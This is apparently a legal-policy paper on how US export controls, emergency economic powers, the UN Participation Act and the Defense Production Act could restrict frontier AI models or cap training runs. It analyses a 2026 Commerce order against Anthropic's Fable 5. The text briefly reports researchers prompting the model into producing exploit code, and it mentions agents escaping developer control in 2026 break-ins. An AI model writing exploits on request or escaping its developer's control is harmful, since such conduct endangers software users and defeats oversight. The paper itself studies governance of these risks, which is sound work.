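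The precedent is limited, though, because China does not belong to Wassenaar and the members have only promised to control what they export. None of them has used the list to restrict what its own companies develop at home.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. Amazon researchers then used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

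The administration turned to export controls after it failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The requirement would last until further notice, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

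Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, whom the order did not bar from using the models. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw had led the government to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work.

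Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. It rested on two provisions, and neither is an easy fit.

15 C.F.R. § 744.22 lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user in certain countries, including China and Russia. But Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in every country, including ordinary users with no obvious connection to Chinese or Russian intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

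50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) is broader. It authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly mentions informing a person that a license is required. However, it applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed those steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

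Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He explained that "is informed" letters, unlike license applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). This may well be right about letters in general, but it does not explain how BIS could use § 4817 if nobody had first identified the models as an emerging technology.

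### How the restrictions ended

In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a license. The list included more than 100 organizations, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also exempted the organizations' foreign employees, because otherwise an American bank, for example, would have needed a license for each foreign analyst who used the model. It did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

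He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

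So the government obtained promises about future models in return for lifting a control on two existing ones, without having to defend the control in court. Kessler told the same House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not use the voluntary review in Trump's June order.

An international agreement could supply the published standard that this episode lacked. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two standards a government might apply. The government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defense works under the first standard and fails under the second, and nobody outside the government knew which one Commerce was using. If two governments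 agreed on a test and a passing score, BIS could put both into a rule and apply them to every developer.

### Weights, outputs and access

The legal dispute is about what Anthropic allegedly exported. The government's case is strongest if the export was the model's weights, weaker if it was the model's answers, and weakest if it was only the ability to use the model.

The government's case is strongest for model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them "the actual technology item itself". Sending them abroad looks like an ordinary export of technology, and giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches the same conclusion about the employee. But customers never receive Fable 5's weights, which stay on servers Anthropic controls. An order limited to weights would therefore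 have stopped some of Anthropic's own researchers from working but left the public service running.

A model's answers do reach the customer. The EAR define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein argues that this could cover an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. Such an answer might help develop a controlled item, such as the products connected with intrusion software that BIS listed in 2021. But the 2021 rule does not cover information shared to report or fix a software flaw, which would exclude much of the defensive work that people did with Fable 5.

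The Harvard essay replies more simply that Lutnick's letter imposed a license requirement on the models and never mentioned outputs. The letter also named no controlled item that the outputs would help anyone develop, which Mayer Brown noticed too. A letter that named the dangerous outputs would be easier to defend, but it would restrict less, because the company could comply by filtering those outputs and keep selling the model. The June order would then be justified only if the filters did not work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did.

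The letter restricted remote access, and the Harvard essay's argument on this point is strong. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer but not the model's weights, source code or design. If this is not a release, Commerce had no power under the deemed-export rule to cut off access for foreigners living in the United States.

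In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat foreign customers' use of software on a remote server as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Cloud companies have relied on them for years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic could hardly deny the danger, since it has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code that people write. Yet under the EAR, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not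 a deemed export.

The comparison is good but imperfect. Distillation can copy much of what a model does without recovering its weights, and a large laboratory can automate it. This risk would justify limits on customers who send millions of questions, but the June order treated a person who asked one question the same way.

Rozenshtein's view is closer to the Harvard essay's than people suggest when they contrast the essay with his description of the legal framework as "plausible." He was writing on June 15, before the letter was public, and he also thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The Harvard essay has the better reading of the regulations for the order that Commerce issued. Rozenshtein is more useful on the orders that Commerce could have issued, because a control on weights, or on particular dangerous outputs, would have a much firmer basis.

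### The bill on remote access

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. It makes it harder for the government to argue that BIS already has this power, because the House would then have had little reason to pass it. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needs additional authority.

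The older BIS opinions are better evidence of what the 2018 statute means than one chamber's vote on an unfinished bill. The vote does not settle the question, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law. For someone planning an AI agreement, the bill matters mainly because it would fix the weakest part of the June order. If it became law and BIS put a model on the control list, the government could delay foreign access to that model without having to argue that a conversation with it is an export, but would still have no power over an American using the model in the United States.

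### Model weights come off the control list

BIS has put model weights on the control list before. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. The entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule. Kessler told BIS enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and no company ever had to obey the control on weights.

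Drafters can still use the rule as a model. It shows that BIS can define a class of AI models by the size of the training run, using the same figure that an international cap might use, and can apply the control to every developer through a published regulation. It also shows that the Biden administration took a narrow view of what to control, since the entry covered a model's weights but not its ordinary use.

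The Trump administration completed the repeal five months after its order to Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this removes the entry for model weights. BIS does not appear to have replaced it with another rule on models. It could list model weights again, and Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for items BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. It is harder to know whether BIS has sent other developers letters like the one Anthropic received, because the letters are private.

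The November rule controls computing power by requiring a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center if the exporter knows that the center will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data center that starts serving such customers after receiving the chips also needs a license. Renting computing time is a form of remote access, but BIS attached the license requirement to the chips rather than declaring the rental itself an export. This approach is much easier to defend than the June letter, and it suggests that officials writing a public rule were less confident about controlling access directly.

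### Delaying a release

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company may release a model until 90 days after a government has tested it. BIS could enforce part of this by adding the weights of untested models to its export control list, refusing licenses to send them abroad, and sending a letter to any developer that tried. This would stop a company from placing copies of the model in foreign data centers, where many companies run their models to give nearby customers faster service.

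An export control order would not stop a release to Americans. The June order did so only because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users on a Friday evening. A company that expected such an order could build a system to check passports or residence documents, then release the model to citizens and permanent residents on the first day. The system would be expensive and unpopular, and large employers would struggle to keep foreign staff from using a shared tool. A company in a close race might still prefer it to waiting 90 days.

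Open release is a bigger gap. Section 734.7 of the EAR generally excludes technology and software that have been published without restrictions. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have tried this argument for Fable 5, although the company had offered public access to the model while keeping its weights secret. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has a much better claim to the exclusion, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not control published weights. Export law is therefore weakest against open release, which nobody can reverse, and an agreement on delays would need some other power to cover it.

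### Stopping a training run at home

BIS cannot directly order an American company to stop training a model in Texas with American staff. ECRA gives it power over exports, reexports and transfers inside foreign countries, and over US persons' work on the listed subjects. A domestic training run is none of these. Commerce could argue that a finished model might one day help a foreign intelligence service, but that is true of almost any advanced technology, and accepting the argument would turn a law about exports into a general power to license research. BIS would have to restrict the run indirectly, through the people who work on it, the chips it uses or the customers who pay for it.

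The most direct way to restrict training through export controls is to limit what foreign staff can see. Training code is source code, and showing controlled source code to a foreign engineer in the United States is a deemed export. BIS could list the code and technology used for runs above 10^26 operations and refuse licenses for foreign employees. This could badly disrupt a laboratory that depended on them, but it would probably slow a run rather than stop it, since the company could move the work to citizens and permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that even a control on weights could shut out researchers needed to fix the safety problem that worried the government, and that in the long run it would drive away the foreign talent American companies rely on.

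Controls on chips look more promising, because every large training run needs chips and Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, but they do not cover shipments to the United States. The EAR's "foreign direct product rule" extends American controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, or on a factory that uses it. Teter describes how BIS has expanded this rule since 2020 to cover a very wide range of products. But a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so a delivery from Taiwan to Texas is not a reexport. BIS also cannot recall chips that American companies have already installed in the United States.

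It can do much more about training abroad. The November rule applies once a data center provides Chinese customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second scores 16,000, so 750 of these chips reach the threshold. At 40% of full speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS could write a similar rule for chips bound for American companies' own data centers overseas, with a threshold based on the agreed cap, though the companies would probably respond by training in the United States.

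The last route applies to cloud companies that train models for foreign customers, not to developers that train models for themselves. If an American cloud company trains a model for a Chinese customer's American subsidiary and the weights then go to China, the transfer is an export. The AI Diffusion Rule warned cloud companies about such arrangements. The limits on US persons could also apply if the work supported a foreign military intelligence agency. Otherwise, the controls have a recognized gap for foreign customers who rent chips inside the United States. In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed a Cloud Security Act to address this gap, but it would only let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

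BIS can also use a company's desire for foreign access to its models as leverage. Anthropic made promises about future models while negotiating to restore access for its foreign customers and staff. In a similar negotiation, BIS could ask a company to promise to respect a training cap, or it could make the cap a condition of an export license. The company could challenge the condition as unrelated to the export, but it would lose foreign sales during each week of litigation. This leverage is weakest against a company that plans to keep its new model in-house and use it to build the next one, because that company does not need an export license until it has something to sell abroad.

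## Using emergency economic powers

A president who cannot stop a domestic training run with export controls would probably turn next to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Presidents have used it since 1977 to freeze foreign assets and ban trade with hostile governments. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which IEEPA was the only or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies that presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

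The history of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) weighs against using it on an American laboratory. IEEPA replaced the peacetime powers in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which President Roosevelt used in March 1933 to close every bank in the country. Congress thought presidents had stretched the old law too far, so it did not include the power to regulate purely domestic transactions in IEEPA.

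### What the statute requires

The president can use emergency economic powers only to deal with a threat to the national security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and have its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The president must first declare a national emergency about that threat, may not use the powers for any other purpose, and must make a new declaration before using them against a new threat.

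The president's powers under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section include the power to "block", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit" dealings in property, such as acquiring, using, transferring, importing and exporting it. But this covers only property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

The statutory verbs "prohibit" and "use" clearly cover a company training a model in Texas, since training a model is a use of chips. If a foreigner had an interest in the chips or the model, the president could forbid the company to use them for a training run above 10^26 operations. The difficulty is finding that interest and, to a lesser degree, a foreign threat.

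If the order did apply, companies would have strong reasons to comply. The civil penalty is up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an illegal $5 billion chip purchase could cost the buyer $10 billion in penalties. Willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. The president can also demand records and reports under oath about the covered transactions. The statute protects companies that obey from liability for what the order made them do, so a customer could not win damages over a contract the company had to cancel.

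### Where the threat comes from

Judges rarely second-guess a president's declaration of an emergency. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the one President Carter declared over the Iranian hostages in 1979. A company challenging an order would have a better chance arguing that the order does not meet the statute's requirement to "deal with" the declared threat.

A rival country's AI program is clearly a foreign threat, but the government would have to explain why the president should respond to Chinese AI by restraining an American company. It would answer that the American cap is needed to get a Chinese one. The Supreme Court accepted in *Dames & Moore* that a president could use frozen Iranian assets as a bargaining chip. But those assets belonged to Iran, the other side in the negotiation, and here the president would be bargaining with an American company's freedom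 to use its own computers.

The Court of International Trade, a federal trial court, was skeptical of a similar argument in May 2025. President Trump had put tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China to pressure them to act against drug smuggling. The court held that such pressure does not "deal with" smuggling merely because it might persuade a government to help. Higher courts later ruled against the tariffs for other reasons, so they did not settle this point. A mutual cap is more closely connected to the threat it addresses, since China would have to limit the dangerous activity itself in return.

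A company's own model is harder to call a foreign threat. If the danger is that Chinese spies will steal it or foreign criminals will misuse it, the source is partly abroad. President Obama declared an emergency in 2015 over cyberattacks by people outside the United States. A threat of this kind could justify security rules and limits on foreign customers, but it would hardly justify limiting the size of a training run. If the danger is that the model will escape its developer's control, as agents did in the break-ins of 2026, the threat starts in an American data center. The government might reply that developers take these risks because they are racing foreign rivals. A court that deferred to the president might accept this, though the same argument would make almost any risky American industry with foreign competitors a foreign threat.

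### Looking for a foreign interest

Large AI developers have foreign investors, such as Japan's SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI. Under ordinary company law, however, a shareholder has no direct claim on the company's computers.

The government would point out that courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The charity legally owned its money but spent it on people abroad, and the court thought their benefit was enough of an interest. But an AI company whose foreign investors hope for a profit differs from a charity that exists to help foreigners. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, IEEPA would cover nearly every large company on the American stock market. The Treasury Department's own practice also supports a narrower reading, since it automatically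 treats a company's property as blocked only when sanctioned people own at least 50% of the company.

Foreign customers give the government a stronger case for using these powers, depending on what they buy. If a Chinese firm pays an American cloud company to train a model, the Chinese firm has an interest in the contract and probably in the finished weights, so the president could forbid the deal. Foreign subscribers don't give the government the same basis for stopping a developer's own training run, because they have paid to use an existing model and have no claim on the next one.

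The president could still restrict sales to those subscribers. Bullock and colleagues suggest a partial licensing system, in which American developers would have to pass safety evaluations before selling AI subscriptions abroad. Under IEEPA, the government would not have to prove that access to a model is an export, which is one problem with Commerce's June order to Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services". But a rule on foreign sales would not stop a company from training the model or releasing it to Americans.

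Imported chips are the most promising source of the foreign interest that IEEPA requires. Export controls do not cover a delivery from Taiwan to Texas, but IEEPA expressly covers "importation". A president could require a license to import advanced chips and grant licenses only to buyers who promised to stay under the cap. The Taiwanese manufacturer or server assembler would often have an interest in the goods or the sale, although the argument would be more complicated if an American chip designer took ownership before shipment.

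This would be a slow way to enforce a cap. The foreign seller's interest normally ends once the buyer has paid and taken delivery, so the rule would not cover chips already in American data centers. A company with 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier could still pass 10^26 operations in about a month. Factories in Arizona also make some advanced chips. The import rule could have a large effect over several years, because companies constantly need more and better chips. The license condition is the main legal weakness. The buyer would argue that a power over a foreign sale does not let the president control what an American does with the goods for years afterward.

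### The tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* made it less likely that courts would read IEEPA very broadly. Two groups of small businesses and twelve states had challenged tariffs that Trump imposed under IEEPA in 2025. One set, meant to fight drug trafficking, began at 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. The other, meant to fight trade deficits, put at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Trump changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

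The government relied on the power to "regulate" importation. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this does not include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that "regulate" is a broad word, but said people do not usually understand it to include taxing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, can regulate trading in securities but cannot tax it, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also applies "regulate" to exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. The other verbs in IEEPA's list let a president control transactions but not raise revenue.

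The six justices disagreed about whether they also needed the major questions doctrine. Under this rule, courts want clear words from Congress before reading a statute to grant a power of vast economic or political importance. The Court used it in 2023 to stop President Biden from canceling $430 billion in student loans. Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, thought it applied with special force to tariffs, because taxing is a core power of Congress and no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in nearly 50 years. He refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Roberts's discussion of the doctrine is not binding precedent because only three justices supported it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed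 Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains.

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented. He thought that IEEPA clearly allowed tariffs and that the doctrine did not apply to foreign affairs. Congress has given presidents broad powers over foreign affairs since the country's founding, so he saw no reason to read such laws narrowly. Roberts replied that the president has no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, even if they affect foreign relations. He left open whether the doctrine applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

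### Does the ruling cover a ban?

Congress put the word "prohibit" in the statute, which distinguishes an order forbidding a training run from a tariff. The Court called tariffs different "in kind, not degree" from the powers listed in the statute, and cited blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what presidents may do. It also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. A government lawyer could fairly argue that the case was about taxation and that a ban raises no money.

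The company would instead quote the U.S. Supreme Court's statement that the verbs cover actions against foreigners and against "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer is not obviously engaged in foreign commerce when it trains its own model in Texas, even if it sells other models abroad. The company would add that no president has used IEEPA to limit private research at home, and that a cap on the largest training runs would affect companies worth trillions of dollars. Facts like these led Roberts to ask for clear authorization.

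Six justices did not rely on the major questions doctrine in the tariff case, so the Court would not necessarily apply it to a ban on chip imports. Kagan's group had dissented in several earlier cases where the Court used the doctrine, and might apply the word "prohibit" as written. Kavanaugh's group would probably treat an import ban as a foreign affairs matter. Kavanaugh complained that Roberts's approach might rule out import quotas, which suggests he expected the ruling to cause problems beyond taxes.

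A direct cap on domestic training would be much harder to defend than an import ban, even before the justices who dissented in *Learning Resources*. Kavanaugh acknowledged that most foreign policy has effects at home, but he also stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. Jackson, writing alone, said Congress had meant to grant a power to freeze and control foreign property transactions. A judge could reject the domestic cap without mentioning the major questions doctrine, by finding no foreign interest in the company's chips or model. An import ban would therefore probably survive the ruling, but a domestic cap probably would not.

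The ruling does close off one design for an agreement, in which two governments charge a fee for each operation above a threshold. Some economists favor fees as a way to limit harmful activities. But if IEEPA were the American government's only authority for the fee, it would look very much like the tariffs that the Court rejected.

### The exemption for informational materials

The Berman Amendment, which Congress added to IEEPA in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". These materials include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds, in any format. Congress wanted Americans to be able to exchange ideas even with people in countries under sanctions.

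The words "or indirectly" were an obstacle for Trump in 2020, when he tried to use IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government said it was banning business services, such as hosting, and not the videos. A federal judge in Washington blocked the ban after finding that it would still indirectly restrict the videos and other materials that users exchanged. *TikTok v. Trump and the Uncertain Future of National Security Based Restrictions* (2023) concludes that it had proven unclear how IEEPA applied to foreign data collection and that new legislation might be necessary. Congress passed a law aimed specifically at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

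An AI company would argue that a model's answers are at least as informational as TikTok videos. The government would reply that Treasury has long limited the exemption to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction. The exemption covers an article already in a database, but it may not cover one that an American writes to order for a sanctioned customer. Since a model produces each answer on request, the government could call its work a service. The TikTok decision makes that argument harder, although much of what TikTok users exchanged already existed.

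Model weights raise the opposite problem, because the file exists before anyone sends it abroad, and so passes Treasury's test, but nobody can read it for ideas as they would a book. Bullock and colleagues treat its status as unsettled, and in discussing free speech they note the argument that weights only tell a computer what to do. The statute lists compact disks and CD-ROMs, which gives the company some support, since a person cannot read those without a machine either. Even so, a person can usually read, watch or hear the material on a disk eventually. The company's argument therefore seems stronger for outputs than for weights.

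Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, raised the issue when it sued over the June order. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), and its complaint accused the government of exceeding both IEEPA and export control law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce did not rely on IEEPA in its letter, so the IEEPA exemption would matter more if a president issued the next such order as a sanction.

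The government has also used the exemption to defend itself. In 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court and banned Americans from providing services to him. The ACLU's *Amended Complaint* (2025) argued that the ban restricted speech despite the exemption. The U.S. government's *Governments Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cited the exemption as a reason to doubt that the ban covered the challengers' work. An AI company could use the same reasoning to argue that a ban on cloud "services" does not cover a model's answers.

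The exemption does not cover some exports that other laws control, but it identifies them by citing two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018. The government could argue that controls under ECRA have replaced those sections. Even if a court agreed, model weights are no longer on BIS's control list, so BIS would probably have to list them again before they could fall outside the exemption. The exemption does not affect an import license for chips, which are hardware. It also does not protect domestic training, because it covers only imports and exports.

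### Earlier uses of IEEPA near AI

Three earlier measures show how officials have used or proposed to use IEEPA on computing and AI.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13873, from 2019 | Americans' purchase, import or use of information technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over | In force. Commerce used it against Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and against Chinese technology for connected cars in 2025. |
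| Customer-identification rule for cloud providers, which Commerce proposed in January 2024 | Foreign customers' anonymous use of American cloud computing | Not in force. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. |
| Outbound investment rules, in effect since January 2025 | American investment in certain Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies | Apparently still in force. Congress gave the program its own legal basis in December 2025 but left Treasury time to write new rules. |

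Executive Order 13873 could support a ban on using a Chinese model in the United States. It is a poor basis for limiting an American one, because it concerns technology from foreign adversaries. The Harvard essay similarly rejects it as a basis for the June order, because Executive Order 13873 was designed for imports and Commerce was trying to control access from abroad. A president who wanted to restrict an American developer would need a different order and probably a new emergency declaration.

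The cloud proposal would have helped with a different part of an agreement. American providers would have had to check the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign transactions that could train a powerful model for malicious hacking. Steptoe's *AI and National Security Law* (2024) also lists special measures against particular foreign people and countries. Trump revoked the Biden order that called for the AI training reports, but the plan to identify customers began with an order Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could build on that order. Officials would learn about training that foreigners paid for, but the rule would not require a report on a developer's own run.

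The U.S. Treasury Department's outbound investment rules come closest to a training cap. They forbid Americans to make certain investments in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations. At lower thresholds, investors may have to notify Treasury, and someone with real authority must certify the notice. IEEPA can therefore support a rule that restricts what Americans do based on the size of a training run. But the foreign interest is easy to find here, since the American is buying part of a Chinese company.

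### A vote in the Security Council

The United Nations Participation Act of 1945 separately allows the president to "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" economic relations and communications between foreigners and people under American jurisdiction when the UN Security Council orders economic measures. Congress has already passed this law, so the president can bind private companies without a new implementing act of the kind that was missing in *Medellín*. The president does not have to declare an emergency, and the Berman Amendment does not apply, but the Constitution still protects speech.

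President Johnson used the act against the white minority government of Rhodesia in the 1960s. After the Security Council ordered sanctions, he banned Americans from importing Rhodesian chrome and other goods, and violators risked criminal penalties. In 1971, Congress required the government to allow the chrome in again. Opponents sued, but in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) a federal appeals court held that Congress could break the country's promise to the UN.

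To use the act for AI, the United States and China would first have to take their agreement to the Security Council. The Council would have to find a threat to international peace and make a binding decision, rather than a recommendation, under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers measures short of armed force. The decision would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The American ambassador votes on the president's instructions, so the Senate would have no say.

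The UN Security Council has ordered governments to control private activity before. Resolution 1540 (2004) required every country to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every country to cap training runs. The United States would then have an international duty to do so, but the UN Participation Act might not give the president enough power to carry it out.

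The act covers economic relations and communications with foreigners, which would include chip imports, foreign cloud customers and transfers of weights. It also covers dealings "involving any property subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and a government lawyer would argue that this includes a data center in Texas. An AI company would reply that the phrase still refers to dealings with foreigners. That reading fits the rest of the sentence better, so a president might lack the power to stop a purely domestic training run even if the Security Council voted unanimously for limits.

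## Using the Defense Production Act to limit computing power

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for the national defense. It covers a data center in Texas that an American company runs for itself, because it does not require a foreign buyer or a foreign interest. The difficulty is that Congress wrote the act to make industry produce more, while an AI limit would use it to make companies do less. The Truman administration needed metals and weapons for the Korean War, and most later presidents have also used the act to increase supply. In October 2026 the government was spending DPA money on a natural gas pipeline and power lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

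### The powers in Title I

Title I contains the act's power to give orders. The rest of the act mostly lets the government demand information from companies, arrange voluntary agreements and pay companies to expand.

The Title I power that agencies use routinely is the power to prioritize contracts. When an agency rates a contract, the supplier must fill it before unrated ones, even if a commercial customer ordered first. Federal agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to a government count cited in Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. A rated order to an AI company would give the Pentagon priority over other customers for the same model. The president can also require a company to accept a contract it would rather refuse, if it is capable of fulfilling it.

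A training cap would have to rely on the president's power to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". An order that controls how companies distribute or use these resources is an allocation order. Chips are materials, cloud computing is a service and a data center is a facility, so the statute covers nearly everything that a training run uses.

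Congress did restrict these powers in one respect. Before controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The president must also find that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. But the statute ties them to the civilian market, and the Pentagon does not make a finding of scarcity for each rated order. The restriction also mentions only materials, so a government lawyer could argue that an order about cloud services or data centers needs no findings. A judge might see this as a way around the rule, since the chips inside data centers are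 materials.

Presidents have delegated most of this work. A 2012 executive order makes the Commerce Department responsible for chips and data centers, and the Energy Department for electricity. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump also let the Interior Department use some of the energy powers. Interior's first rule under that order requires written findings from the secretary and the president's approval before the department controls the civilian market in a material, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

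### Can an allocation order tell a company to stop?

The statute does not specify whether "allocate" includes telling a company not to act, but Commerce's regulations, in 15 C.F.R. part 700, define it to include this. Section 700.33 provides for three types of allocation order.

| Type | What it requires | How Commerce might use it on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | A company reserves capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place. | A cloud company keeps half of its advanced chips free for defense work. |
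| Directive | A company must "take or refrain from taking certain actions". This can include stopping production or not using certain materials or facilities. | No company may use a data center to take a training run past 10^26 operations. |
| Allotment | A company may use no more than a stated quantity of a material, service or facility for a particular purpose. | Each developer may spend up to 69 million chip-hours on one model. |

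A directive is very close to what a president would need to enforce a cap on computing power. A company has little room to refuse this kind of allocation order, because it must either comply or immediately tell the Commerce Department that it cannot.

Other parts of the same regulations make such an order hard to issue. Commerce may use allocation only if priority orders cannot meet the defense need, or if relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. It must also distribute the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. A cap at 10^26 operations would fall on a handful of companies, which would invoke that rule to contest it. Each order needs an end date, so Commerce would have to keep renewing the cap while the agreement lasted.

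Commerce could remove some of these obstacles by amending its regulations, perhaps quickly. Interior cited a declared energy emergency to put its energy rule into effect without first proposing it. But Commerce cannot amend the statute, and a company could still argue that a flat ban does not "allocate" anything.

### Chips, data centers and electricity

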